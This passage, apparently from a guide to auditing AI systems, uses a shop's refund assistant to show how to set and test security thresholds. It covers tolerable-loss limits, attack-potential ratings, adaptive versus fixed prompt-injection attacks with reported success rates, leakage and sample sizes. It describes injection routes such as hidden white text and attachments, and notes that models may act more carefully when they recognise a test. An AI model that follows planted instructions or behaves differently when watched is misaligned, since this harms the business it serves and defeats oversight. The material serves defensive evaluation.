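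Severity matters because one loss could be the price of a pair of socks or every refund the shop owes that month. A common way to combine severity and probability is to multiply each loss by its probability and add up the results. Losing €50 once a year then counts the same as losing €50,000 once in a thousand years, although the second might close the shop. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implies looking at severity first and probability afterwards. For the refund assistant, that could mean a separate, much stricter limit for large refunds, or a cap in the payment system that makes them impossible.

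Fixing the tolerated loss before the test stops a company from deciding afterwards that a risk is acceptable, but Koessler and colleagues note that it gives companies a reason to skew the estimates instead. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of manipulation "risk hacking", and one of their examples is a provider that collects little data so that it can report no observed harm. A shop that has never searched its inbox for hostile emails will also have zero on record. Entering that zero in the formula would give no limit at all, so the auditor should use a cautious upper estimate until the shop has searched.

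### Starting from a measured baseline

An auditor who uses a baseline doesn't have to ask anyone what loss they would tolerate. In the ISO 21448 example, an emergency braking system must not brake unintentionally more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Betschinske and colleagues explain how to get the human rate from traffic statistics by dividing the distance that all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. To be cautious, the analyst uses a high estimate of the distance and a low estimate of the collisions, and can then add a safety factor.

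The comparison is cautious in one respect, because many false alarms cause no collision. It is too generous in another, because the baseline includes some human collisions that emergency braking can't prevent.

The refund assistant replaces clerks, so their record is an obvious baseline. Suppose last year's clerks received 400 hostile emails and wrongly paid four, a rate of 1%. With a safety factor of two, the assistant's limit would be 0.5%. At 600 emails a year and no approval step, that limit would allow three losses a year, more than the owner said was tolerable. A baseline shows what people have put up with, which isn't always what they would accept if asked, and the owner may never have thought about the clerks' losses.

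Clerks and assistants also fail differently. A clerk won't follow instructions hidden in white text on a white background, and a fraudster who has to persuade a person may not send the same email 500 times. Comparing expected losses over a year is therefore safer than comparing rates alone.

### A threshold from the provider's own claim

Paul and Nandy's *Governance-as-Code* uses a different baseline, the level of robustness that the provider claims in its technical documentation:

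threshold = max(floor, provider's claimed level − tolerated drop)

Each of these is a pass rate, the share of attacks that the system resists. The floor comes from the "state of the art", for example a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. The software records each input with its source, so an assessor can see where the threshold came from and dispute it.

Suppose the floor is 90% and the tolerated drop is two percentage points.

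| Provider's claim | Claim minus drop | Threshold | Attacks that may succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| 91% | 89% | 90% | 10% |

Under the formula, a system that resists 93% of attacks fails if its provider claimed 97% but passes if its provider claimed 91%, so a provider can make the test easier by claiming less. A low claim might put off buyers, however, since the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to publish the level they tested against.

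The threshold can also fall over time if the provider updates its documentation after each release to match the latest result. A system that loses two points per release would go from 97% to 95% to 93% and pass every time until it dropped below the floor. Keeping the first claim as the baseline would prevent this.

The threshold therefore depends mostly on the floor, and a general benchmark may be a poor source for that floor. Paul and Nandy give the example of HELM, a broad evaluation of language models. They also cite HELM as evidence that robustness varies widely between types of task, which is a good reason not to take a single floor from it for an assistant that pays out money. Even a benchmark of prompt injection attacks would only show what current systems achieve. If the best ones resist 95% of attacks, a 95% floor would still let 30 of the shop's 600 hostile emails succeed.

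The formula comes with a second check, that the threshold is no lower than the floor. A threshold calculated with the formula always passes, because the formula takes the larger of the two numbers. The check can catch a different threshold that someone typed in, but not a badly chosen floor.

### What the case studies report

Paul and Nandy tried their framework on two company systems, one of which was an advisory chatbot that they classed as high-risk. Of 200 attacks, 23% extracted the chatbot's instructions and 8% got prohibited advice from it. According to the paper, both figures "exceeded" the threshold from the formula.

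This can't be literally right, because the threshold is a pass rate, while 23% and 8% are attack success rates. If 8% exceeded the minimum pass rate, the chatbot only had to resist fewer than 8% of attacks. Paul and Nandy presumably meant that the pass rates, 77% and 92%, were too low. In that case, a single threshold for both would have to be above 92%.

The paper gives no value for the claimed level, the tolerated drop or the floor, so nobody can confirm this from it. It also reports that the chatbot had not undergone adversarial testing before, so any level of resistance to attack stated in its documentation would have been untested. In the second case study, a filter on a marketing system let through 34% of 150 subtly misleading claims. The paper lists this as a robustness failure, again without giving a threshold.

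The case studies don't test whether the formula produces sensible thresholds, and Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the tolerated drop and the floor currently rest on expert judgment. The failures may still be real, since a chatbot that gives prohibited advice in 8% of attacks sounds bad by almost any standard. An auditor can cite Paul and Nandy's work for the practice of declaring every input and for a way to catch a system that has got worse since its provider documented it, but not to justify any particular number.

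The formula is much better if the floor is based on tolerable harm. For the refund assistant without approval, a limit of 1 in 600 means a floor of 99.83%. A provider then can't get a threshold below 99.83% by claiming only 91%, and a provider that claims 99.99% still has to stay close to that claim.

To avoid the mix-up in the case study, an auditor who measures attack success can rewrite the formula in the same unit:

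highest acceptable success rate = min(success rate at the floor, claimed success rate + tolerated drop)

### From the business case to minimum performance requirements

The Austrian certification company TÜV AUSTRIA combines several sources of thresholds in one procedure, which Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, describe. It leads to *minimum performance requirements*, thresholds that a system must be shown to meet. The developer starts before building the system, or soon after:

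1. Specify the qualities the system needs, and separate those that someone can measure from those that need a qualitative judgement, such as whether a person can intervene in time.
2. Take initial thresholds for the measurable ones from the business case and the law.
3. Refine them through a risk analysis, which should include deliberate attacks.
4. Translate them into metrics, and test them statistically on independent data.

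The refund assistant shows why the third step matters. Suppose it saves the shop €12,000 a year in staff time, and the average unauthorised refund costs €80. The shop breaks even at 150 unauthorised refunds a year. If it receives 600 hostile emails a year, a threshold based only on the business case would allow 25% of attacks to succeed.

The law adds duties but sets few numerical limits. If a hostile email could also make the assistant reveal another customer's address, data protection law gives the shop a reason to write a separate requirement. The risk analysis then covers who would lose what, how often, and which other safeguards would prevent the loss. With one tolerated loss and no approval step, the analysis lowers the limit from 25% to 0.17%.

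TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have encountered mistakes such as unclear business cases, companies that never checked how the AI Act classifies their system, and risk analyses that left out malicious users. If the shop left malicious users out of its risk analysis, it would end up with the 25% figure.

Schweighofer and colleagues base the strictness of the statistical test on the remaining risk that the system's developers "are willing to bear". Security audits need to change this part of the procedure. In the refund case, the developer may be a software company that doesn't bear any of that risk, so the people who would lose the money should have a say in how strict the test is.

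### The objection about false precision

A limit of 1 in 240 may be less reliable than its precision suggests, because it may come from a fraud manager's guess, an untested assumption about a tired employee and a number the owner picked casually. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can exploit uncertain risk estimates to get the result they want and give it a "veneer of plausibility". They recommend that such estimates inform but not determine decisions about the most capable AI systems, at least until the estimates become more reliable.

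They are mainly concerned with rare disasters, such as an attack with a biological weapon, for which there is very little data. The refund assistant is an easier case because it gets hundreds of hostile emails a year, each loss leaves a record, and the shop can correct its estimates within months.

Skipping the calculation doesn't remove the guesses either. An auditor who picks 5% because it sounds strict has accepted 30 losses a year at 600 emails without approval, whether or not anyone worked that out. Running the formula backwards on any proposed threshold shows how many losses a year it would allow, so the owner can object.

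The precision is false only if the auditor hides the uncertainty. Suppose the shop will get between 400 and 2,400 hostile emails, and the employee misses between 5% and 86% of bad refunds. The limit could then be anywhere from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 2,060, which is too wide a range to settle most verdicts. The miss rate varies by a factor of 17 and the number of emails by a factor of six, so the auditor should measure the miss rate first. If the auditor plants bad refund requests and finds that the employee misses between 8% and 15% of them, the range narrows to between 1 in 32 and 1 in 360.

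A system passes if it meets the strict end of the range and fails if it misses the loose end, whatever the true inputs are. If its result falls in between, the auditor can attach a condition to the verdict. For example, if the assistant asks for a bad refund on 1% of hostile emails and the employee stops 90% of those, the shop can expect at most one loss a year as long as it receives no more than 1,000 hostile emails a year. The auditor can pass the assistant up to that volume, and the shop can check that it stays within the limit by counting its emails.

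## Choosing the attacks and the test data

With no employee approving refunds, the owner's tolerance of one loss a year became a limit of one loss per 600 hostile emails. Weak test emails would make that limit easy to meet, so the auditor also has to justify the strength of the attacks. The evidence is usually a fact about the attacker or the live system that someone can look up or measure.

### What the attacker knows

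*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels of access to a model. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal numbers. A more limited attacker can send inputs and see the scores the model gives to possible outputs, and the most limited sees only the final output. The audit assumes that the refund assistant's customers see only a reply and whether the money arrives. The auditor can support this assumption by checking who has access to the assistant's instructions and whether the assistant reveals them to a customer who asks.

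The assistant's underlying model also matters. If anyone can rent the same model, a fraudster can build a rough copy of the assistant, practise on it in private, and send the shop only the emails that worked on the copy.

Testers may know more than the attacker described in the security claim. For example, testers who can read the assistant's instructions might find in a day an attack that would take an outsider weeks. This extra knowledge makes a pass more convincing, but after a failure the auditor still has to judge whether an outsider could have found the same attack.

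Extra knowledge should never make an attacker less successful, because the attacker can ignore it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "hardness inversion" for a result in which a system resists a stronger attacker better than a weaker one, and treats it as a sign of an incomplete test. According to *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020), testers have often applied white-box attacks incorrectly, which can produce wrong results. If testers who have read the instructions succeed less often than testers who haven't, the auditor should look for a fault in the test before crediting the result to the assistant.

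### How many attempts the attacker gets

The experts' average of 15 emails is a reason to give each tester 15 attempts. The shop might argue for ten, because it blocks a sender after ten failed emails. Under Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the manual that laboratories use to evaluate the security of IT products, evaluators should confirm for themselves any assumption about how many attempts are possible. Here the auditor could send eleven emails from one address and a twelfth from a new one. If the twelfth gets through, the block doesn't justify limiting testers to ten attempts.

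The number of attempts an attacker gets can affect the result more than the defence does. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested a detector that screens web pages before an AI agent reads them. The detector blocked 94.5% of the original attack pages. But an automated attacker allowed up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks succeeded in 84.2% of them with the detector in place, compared with 93.6% without it. Almost all the successful attacks against the detector (848 of 862) were on pages it had let through.

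### Rating the attacker's effort

Attackers also differ in time, skill and equipment. Common Criteria combines these into a score called *attack potential*, which measures the effort needed to exploit a weakness. The evaluator gives each attack points for five factors and adds them up. The last two columns apply the scale to two invented attackers of the refund assistant.

| Factor | Possible points | Opportunist | Specialist |
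|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (known to a few individuals) | Public: 0 | Has the assistant's instructions: 7 |
| Access | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | Can email the shop: 0 | Can email the shop: 0 |
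| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built kinds) | Laptop: 0 | Laptop: 0 |
| Total | | 4 | 17 |

Under Common Criteria, a total of 0 to 9 is "basic", 10 to 13 "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 "moderate", 20 to 24 "high", and 25 or more "beyond high". A product that claims to resist moderate attackers fails if any working attack needs 19 points or fewer. If an attack needs more, the evaluator records the weakness as "residual", and the product can still pass. In the EU's certification scheme, which uses these ratings, the "substantial" level requires resistance to basic attackers, and the "high" level requires resistance to at least enhanced-basic attackers (Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*).

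With this scale, the auditor can replace "we used skilled testers" with a statement that a reader can check. If the owner claims only that the assistant resists basic attackers, the testers can be people familiar with AI assistants who have a week each. If the claim extends to moderate attackers, the audit needs experts who have a month and access to the assistant's instructions.

The attack potential score can't replace the threshold. Common Criteria was written for products that fail if a single attack within the claimed range works, whereas the shop tolerates a small rate of successful attacks. Its basic model also leaves out attacks that depend on unlikely chance events, which matters because the refund assistant may react differently each time it reads the same email. The shop therefore uses the attack potential to decide who the testers are and what they are given, and bases the verdict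 on the 1 in 600 limit.

The points are conventions. The manual describes them as "not mathematically proven" and allows evaluators to adjust them to the technology. Malacario and colleagues repeat a criticism that the whole analysis is too generic and subjective. They also note that the score does not include how much damage an attack would do.

Researchers sometimes adapt the factors. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) bases the knowledge score on whether the attacker had white-, grey- or black-box access to the system. It leaves out time because most of the attacks exploit characteristics of the hardware. Leaving out a factor can only lower the total, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the standard ones.

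Ratings also become outdated, so an attack-potential score in the audit file needs a date. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) applies a similar scale to car electronics, where changes in what experts know can move the combined score for time and expertise by up to 16 points. That is more than the 14 points covered by the widest of the scale's three bounded bands. The refund specialist's 17 points could fall to zero if someone published the assistant's instructions with a ready-made email that anyone could copy.

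### Temperature, tools and safeguards

Some settings describe the system rather than the attacker, and the best evidence for them is the live configuration. Common Criteria requires evaluators to check that the product they test has the configuration the evaluation covers. For the refund assistant, this means testing with the live model version, sampling temperature, instructions, tools and safeguards, even if a temperature of zero would make the results easier to repeat.

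The test assistant also needs a working refund tool, connected to a copy of the payment system with the same rules. Without it, no email can trigger a refund and the assistant passes automatically. Other tools matter because they can bring in hostile text. For example, the order lookup might return a delivery note that the fraudster wrote.

Safeguards should be on during the test if the claim covers the whole system. The auditor can repeat part of the test with each safeguard off to see how much the result depends on it. A safeguard that relies on people noticing something odd needs its own evidence. In *BrowseSafe++*, 194 successful attacks changed something on a website, and in 182 of these the agent also completed the user's task. A user who watched only for unfinished tasks would have missed most of these attacks.

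The audit file could record the settings like this.

| Setting | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Public information; a second group also has the instructions | Access records, and a test of whether the assistant reveals its instructions |
| Effort | Proficient testers, one week each | Attack-potential rating, with its date |
| Attempts | 15 emails per tester | Expert estimate, and a test of the sender block |
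| Permitted content | Any text or attachment that the mail server accepts | Mail server settings |
| Temperature | 0.7 | Live configuration on the test date |
| Tools | Order lookup, replies, refunds | Live configuration |
| Safeguards | Spam filter and payment rules on | Live configuration; part of the test repeated with each off |

### The 8/255 limit and how it became customary

The shop's mail server limits what a fraudster can send. In tests of image classifiers, researchers more often limit the attacker with a number taken from earlier papers.

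Each pixel in a digital colour image has red, green and blue values between 0 and 255. Under a limit of 8/255, the attacker can alter any number of pixels but can change each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range.

The limit started as a stand-in for changes that people don't notice. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained networks to resist a precisely defined set of changes. They chose the set to capture how similar two images look, and called for better measures of that similarity. For CIFAR-10, a collection of photos 32 pixels wide, they used a limit of 8, which they didn't base on what a particular attacker could do. Their network still classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attack.

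The public leaderboard *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) then helped make the number standard. To rank defences on equal terms, it fixed the limit at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photos. These limits were already "established in the literature", and researchers had chosen them so that an image's correct label should stay the same.

By 2026, precedent was often the only reason given for a perturbation limit. *SORA* (2026) used 8/255 for most of its images because this was "similar to all previous works", but lowered the limit to 3/255 for greyscale medical images to keep the changes imperceptible and avoid altering what the images showed. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) used 4/255 as its main limit and 8/255 as a check.

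The 8/255 limit is customary, which is a good reason to use it when comparing a new defence with older ones. That doesn't mean it fits a real attacker, and critics have called it both too strict and too loose.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. They also point out that moving a whole image by one pixel is hard to see but usually counts as a large change under limits of this kind.

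By contrast, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors catch almost all the altered images. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), people who looked closely could also see the changes in a minority of images, and on one measure the changes were about as noticeable as cropping an image by two pixels and resizing it.

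Both criticisms can be right because one concerns an attacker who doesn't care whether anybody notices, and the other concerns an attacker who has to get past a detector. The number 8 wasn't based on either kind of attacker.

An auditor can use the customary limit of 8/255 as a quick first test, though a pass doesn't prove that the system is secure. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a system that can't resist small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too, but a system that resists them may still fail.

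To choose a limit for a real system, the auditor should ask what the attacker has to preserve. If a shop accepts photos of broken goods, a fraudster can photograph somebody else's broken kettle or generate a picture of one. The photo only has to look like a broken kettle, so no limit on pixel changes is appropriate.

Where a pixel limit makes sense, it's better to test several limits. Suppose classifier A resists 70% of attacks at 4/255 and 30% at 8/255, while classifier B resists 60% and 45%. The choice of limit then determines which classifier looks more robust. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes an alternative in which the auditor searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier on each image, and can then work out the result for any limit.

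### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

A fixed test uses the same list of attacks on every system. An adaptive attacker designs or adjusts the attack to get past the particular defence. The refund assistant needs to be tested with adaptive attacks because its threat model includes a fraudster who, after getting no money, can change the email and try again.

Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed ones. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two of the defences against prompt injection, the success rate was as low as 1% with fixed attacks and above 95% with adaptive ones. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues, in which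 adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of eight defences.

Studies from 2026 found a wider range of results. The first three rows below come from *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, which tested defences on two kinds of web agent. The fourth comes from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, which averaged the rates for the most successful attack on each defence. The last comes from *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*.

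| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, first agent | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard, second agent | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, first agent | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| Average of several defences on a small open model | 21.7% | 41.8% |
| Progent | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The attack success rate against DeAction hardly rose, but the fixed attacks already succeeded 70.4% of the time. Progent is the real exception. It works outside the model's own text processing, which may make it harder to bypass by rewording an attack.

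However, Progent's result is also a hardness inversion. An adaptive attacker could always have used the fixed attacks, so the true success rate of the best adaptive attack can't be below 4.2%. The researchers tried only one handwritten type of adaptive attack, in three runs, and concluded only that Progent resisted that type. Success rates also stayed low in *PromptArmor* (2025) when the defence's own developers tested it with an automated tool that adapted its attacks. An audit file should therefore record who adapted the attacks, for how long and with what feedback, as well as the fact that they were adaptive.

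A very high adaptive rate needs the same care. Nasr and colleagues assumed the attacker had a lot of computing power because they wanted to test whether the defences could fail, not how much effort that would take. Their 95% therefore doesn't mean 95% of the shop's hostile emails would succeed. The auditor can use the attack-potential rating to decide how much adaptation is realistic. For the opportunist, that might be a week of trying new emails after seeing which ones failed.

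Fixed attacks are still useful for checking whether an update has made the assistant worse, because the auditor can repeat the same test. They might also suit a narrow claim about mass emails that aren't tailored to this shop.

### Defining the application domain

The *application domain* is the set of inputs and conditions in which a system is meant to work. TÜV AUSTRIA's definition, as Schweighofer and colleagues set it out, has three parts:

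1. how the inputs arise in practice and where the system operates;
2. the technical requirements for an input, such as the resolution of a photo;
3. the sampling plan, which explains how to draw independent test cases from the domain.

An informed person can use the first two parts to decide whether the system is suitable for a particular input, and needs the third to interpret the result.

Their example is a system that looks for scratches in the paint of metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. The system scores 80% in a test.

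| Sampling plan | Share of red parts in the test | What 80% accuracy can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Choose parts at random from production | 20% | The system may be right about every blue part and wrong about every red one |
| Choose equal numbers of each colour | 50% | Even if it is right about every blue part, it must be right about at least 60% of the red ones |

The first plan shows how often the system will be right in the factory. The second gives more weight to a rare colour, which may or may not be what the buyer wants. Readers need to know which plan was used to understand what the 80% means.

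The same choice can reverse the verdict on the refund assistant. Suppose 80% of the hostile emails it receives hide instructions in the text and 20% hide them in an attachment. The auditor sends 500 of each, and the assistant wrongly pays out on four of the attachment emails and none of the others. Attacks succeed in 0.4% of the whole test, well over the limit of 1 in 600 (0.17%). If the auditor weights the results to match the inbox, the rate is 0.16% and the assistant just passes. But if fraudsters notice the weakness and switch to attachments, the rate rises to 0.8%, or about five losses a year, so it would be a mistake to pass the assistant on the inbox mix alone.

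TÜV AUSTRIA considers test data representative if the cases are independent random samples drawn according to the definition. People may read the definition differently, so the standard is how a reasonably informed user would understand it. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have found developers who tested systems only on data from German-speaking countries but meant to sell them across Europe. They have also seen developers imitate difficult operating conditions with image filters instead of collecting pictures in those conditions.

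### Coverage instead of a random sample

Random sampling works for metal parts because the parts don't change in response to inspection, whereas attackers change their inputs to get past a defence. Gilmer and colleagues explain that an attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a stable distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and learn to recognise. Once the attacks depend on the model, there is no fixed distribution to sample from.

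The auditor can still draw ordinary customer emails at random to measure how often the assistant makes wrong refunds without an attack. For hostile emails, a binomial test or confidence bound supports a conclusion only about other emails from the same source, not about new attacks that fraudsters will invent. The auditor needs a separate argument that the test covered the important kinds of attack.

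The auditor can make that argument with a grid. The hostile text could arrive in the email, an attachment, a delivery note or the returns form. The attacker could want a refund that nobody owes, a larger refund than the rules allow, or somebody else's refund. If customers write in three languages, there are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations, and testing each with 20 emails takes 720 emails. The auditor then has to give a reason for every combination left empty.

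*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* shows why the attacker's goals belong in the grid. A defence called ICD gives the agent examples of refusing to enter passwords. Against ICD, attacks on login pages succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for all attacks. A test that used only login pages would have made ICD look much more effective than it was.

At its stricter levels, Common Criteria similarly requires a methodical search for weaknesses. Evaluators describe in advance what evidence they will examine and how they will derive possible attacks from it, and they can't examine just a sample of that evidence. In other work they may use samples, mainly when the material is fairly uniform. An error in the sample then casts doubt on the whole set, even after the developer has corrected it. By the same reasoning, if one email with an attachment triggers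 an unauthorised refund, the auditor should test more attachments instead of waiting for the developer to block that one email.

A grid covers only the kinds of attack that somebody thought of. A second team can check for gaps by attacking the assistant without seeing the grid. If they find an attack that doesn't fit any of the combinations, the grid is incomplete.

Attackers may also avoid the AI. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* notes that a reasonable attacker will probably take an easier route if one exists, and may turn to the AI once defences block that route. A fraudster who can get a refund by phoning an employee has little reason to write emails that trick the AI. The auditor can leave phone calls out of the test, but should record the exclusion and reconsider it if the shop tightens its phone checks.

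### Leakage, public tests and ageing attacks

*Leakage* occurs when information from the test data gets into the system's development, or when the data contain clues that won't exist in real use. It inflates the results. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a well-known case in which researchers trained a model to detect pneumonia from 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients. They first split the images at random, so images of the same patient could end up in both the training and validation data. The model could then recognise patients instead of the disease, and its performance fell when the researchers split the data by patient.

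If the developer trains the assistant on one version of a hostile email and the auditor tests it on another that differs only in the name and order number, the test partly measures memorization. The auditor should keep all versions of an attack together, in either the training data or the test data.

Another of TÜV AUSTRIA's examples has a less obvious clue: recordings of different bird species come in different audio formats, and a model learns to recognise the format instead of the song. Similarly, if every hostile test email comes from a new account, the assistant could pass the test by distrusting new accounts, but still pay a fraudster who has been a customer for years. A language model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it would with real customers, so apart from the attack, the test emails should look like ordinary ones.

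Under TÜV AUSTRIA's rule, developers should not be able to inspect the test data. Public attack sets break this rule because developers can read them. Nasr and colleagues criticise the common practice of reusing published lists of attacks that worked on earlier models. Developers may since have trained their systems on those lists, deliberately or not.

An auditor can run a public set of attack emails for comparison, then write new ones of the same kinds and base the verdict on those. If the assistant resists 99% of the public emails and 90% of the new ones, it may have learned the public set, although the new emails could also be harder. The auditor can keep the new emails secret and still follow the rule that users must be able to see the criteria, by publishing the grid, the number of emails in each combination and the scoring rules. The auditor can release the emails once they are no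 longer in use.

Private attacks also become outdated. Owotogbe and colleagues list changes in attacks, models, data, users and deployment conditions as reasons to reassess a system. Under Common Criteria, evaluators of combined products should similarly re-examine an old weakness if new technology has made it much easier to exploit. For the refund assistant, the audit file can give the date of the newest attack in the set and list the events that require new ones, such as a different model, an additional tool or a published attack on a similar assistant.

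## Deciding how many tests are enough

Suppose the auditor sends the refund assistant 600 hostile emails and none triggers an unauthorised refund. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the assistant meets the limit of 1 in 600 that applies when no employee approves refunds. An assistant whose true rate is exactly 1 in 600 would also produce no unauthorised refunds in 600 emails 37% of the time, and one with twice that rate would do so 13% of the time.

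The true rate is the one the auditor would find by sending an unlimited number of emails from the same source. Any real test only estimates this rate, and the estimate can fall on the wrong side of the limit by chance.

### Putting the burden of proof on the system

A hypothesis test accounts for the possibility that a system did well by luck. The auditor starts with the null hypothesis, which is the assumption that the system falls short, and passes the system only if the results would be unlikely under that assumption. For the refund assistant, the null hypothesis is that the true rate is 1 in 600 or higher. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if the system is exactly at the limit. The system passes if the p-value is at or below an error level that the auditor fixed in advance, usually 5%.

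An auditor makes a Type I error by passing a system that falls short, and a Type II error by withholding a pass from a system that is good enough. The error level limits only the probability of a Type I error.

Schweighofer and colleagues give an example from TÜV AUSTRIA's method, in which a classifier has to be right at least 90% of the time.

| Correct answers | Observed accuracy | p-value | Passes at the 5% level? |
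|---|---|---|---|
| 94 of 100 | 94% | 0.117 | No |
| 188 of 200 | 94% | 0.032 | Yes |

The observed accuracy is 94% in both tests, but a classifier with a true accuracy of only 90% is much less likely to score that high over 200 cases than over 100. The paper writes its hypotheses with the symbol for observed accuracy, which must be a slip. The hypotheses have to be about the true accuracy, because the observed accuracy is known and can be compared with 90% directly.

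Good systems often fail small tests. To pass with 100 cases, the classifier needs at least 96 correct answers, and a classifier with a true accuracy of 94% would reach that only 28% of the time. With 200 cases, its chance of passing rises to 58%. A provider who is confident in the system therefore has a reason to pay for a bigger test. If the auditor instead assumed that the system was good enough until proven otherwise, a provider could pass most easily by testing almost nothing.

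### What justifies a 5% error level

The 5% significance level is a convention. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) reviews a decade of argument about it among statisticians. One group proposed 0.5% for claims of new discoveries, and another replied that researchers should justify the level case by case, based on the consequences of each kind of error, how plausible the claim was beforehand and the sample size.

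Regulators sometimes vary the confidence level with the stakes. FDA's *Sampling Plans*, a set of instructions for inspectors of US medical device makers, suggests 99% confidence for the records of a life-supporting device and 95% for a lower-risk device. To show that attacks succeed less than 1% of the time, an auditor needs 299 tests with no successful attack at 95% confidence, and 459 at 99%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the strength of evidence from the costs:

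required strength of evidence = (cost of a wrong pass ÷ cost of a needless delay) × odds beforehand that the system is bad

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the result is from a good system than from a bad one. Suppose a month's delay costs the shop €1,000 in staff time, and the assistant's true rate is 1 in 60, ten times the limit. At that rate, 600 hostile emails a year would lead to ten refunds of €80 each, or €800. A wrong pass would cost less than a month's delay, so these losses alone don't justify a 5% level. But if fraudsters hear that the trick works and send 2,400 emails asking for refunds on €800 televisions, the shop loses €32,000. With even odds beforehand, the result then has to be 32 times more likely from a good assistant than from a bad one to justify a pass. If a good assistant almost never pays out, that corresponds to an error level of about 3%.

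The required number of tests also depends on what counts as a good system. Kaur compares a bad system with one that produces harmful results half as often. If the bad system's rate is 1%, it takes 915 tests for a clean result to be 100 times likelier from the better system. That is about twice the 459 above, because the better system would often fail such a long test too.

When a test uses a 5% significance level, more than 5% of the systems that pass can be bad. Suppose auditors test 100 assistants that are exactly at the limit and ten that almost never fail. About five of the first group and all ten of the second will pass, so about a third of the passes are wrong.

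### The number of attacks that must fail

If each attack succeeds with probability p and the attacks are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants this chance to be at most 5% for a system exactly at the limit:

(1 − limit)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives the sample size:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − limit)

The calculation is longer if the auditor allows one attack to succeed. The chance of no successes and the chance of exactly one then have to add up to at most 5%:

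(1 − limit)^n + n × limit × (1 − limit)^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05

| Limit | Tests needed if none may succeed | Tests needed if one may succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 60 | 179 | 283 |
| 1 in 240 | 718 | 1,137 |
| 1 in 600 | 1,796 | 2,845 |

Dividing three by the limit gives approximately the number in the middle column. After n clean tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n. For the 600 clean emails, the bound is about 1 in 200, three times the limit. Passing a system when its upper bound is no higher than the limit is equivalent to passing it when the p-value is no higher than 5%.

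Kaur applied this calculation to eight public test sets. Seven are big enough to support a 1% limit if the system gives no harmful answers, but none is big enough to support a 0.1% limit. A system that gives harmful answers to one prompt in a thousand would have a 59% chance of giving none on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts.

Allowing one successful attack requires more tests but makes a good system less likely to fail. These are the chances of passing at a 1% limit.

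| Successes allowed | Tests | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

An assistant whose true rate is half the limit will probably not pass any of these tests. To have a good chance of passing, a developer needs a true rate of about a tenth of the limit, or a much larger test.

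A fraudster could copy a successful attack even if the test allows it. Similarly, FDA's tables have columns for one or two faulty records, but FDA warns its inspectors that this doesn't make any violation acceptable. If the developer fixes the weakness during the test, the auditor should restart the count from zero because the assistant has changed.

Published tables can use a different convention from the formula. For a 5% limit with no failures, the FDA's 95% table lists a minimum of 72 records, whereas the formula gives 59. The FDA's number matches a calculation that allows a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end, rather than 5%. An auditor who copies a sample size from a table should check which convention the table follows.

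### Related attacks

The formula assumes independent attacks, but testers often write one attack and then produce many versions of it. If the assistant resists the first version, it will probably resist the others, so each adds less information than a new attack would. Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective number of tests = number of tests ÷ design effect

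Here m is the number of versions of each attack. The correlation ρ is 0 if the results for different versions are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

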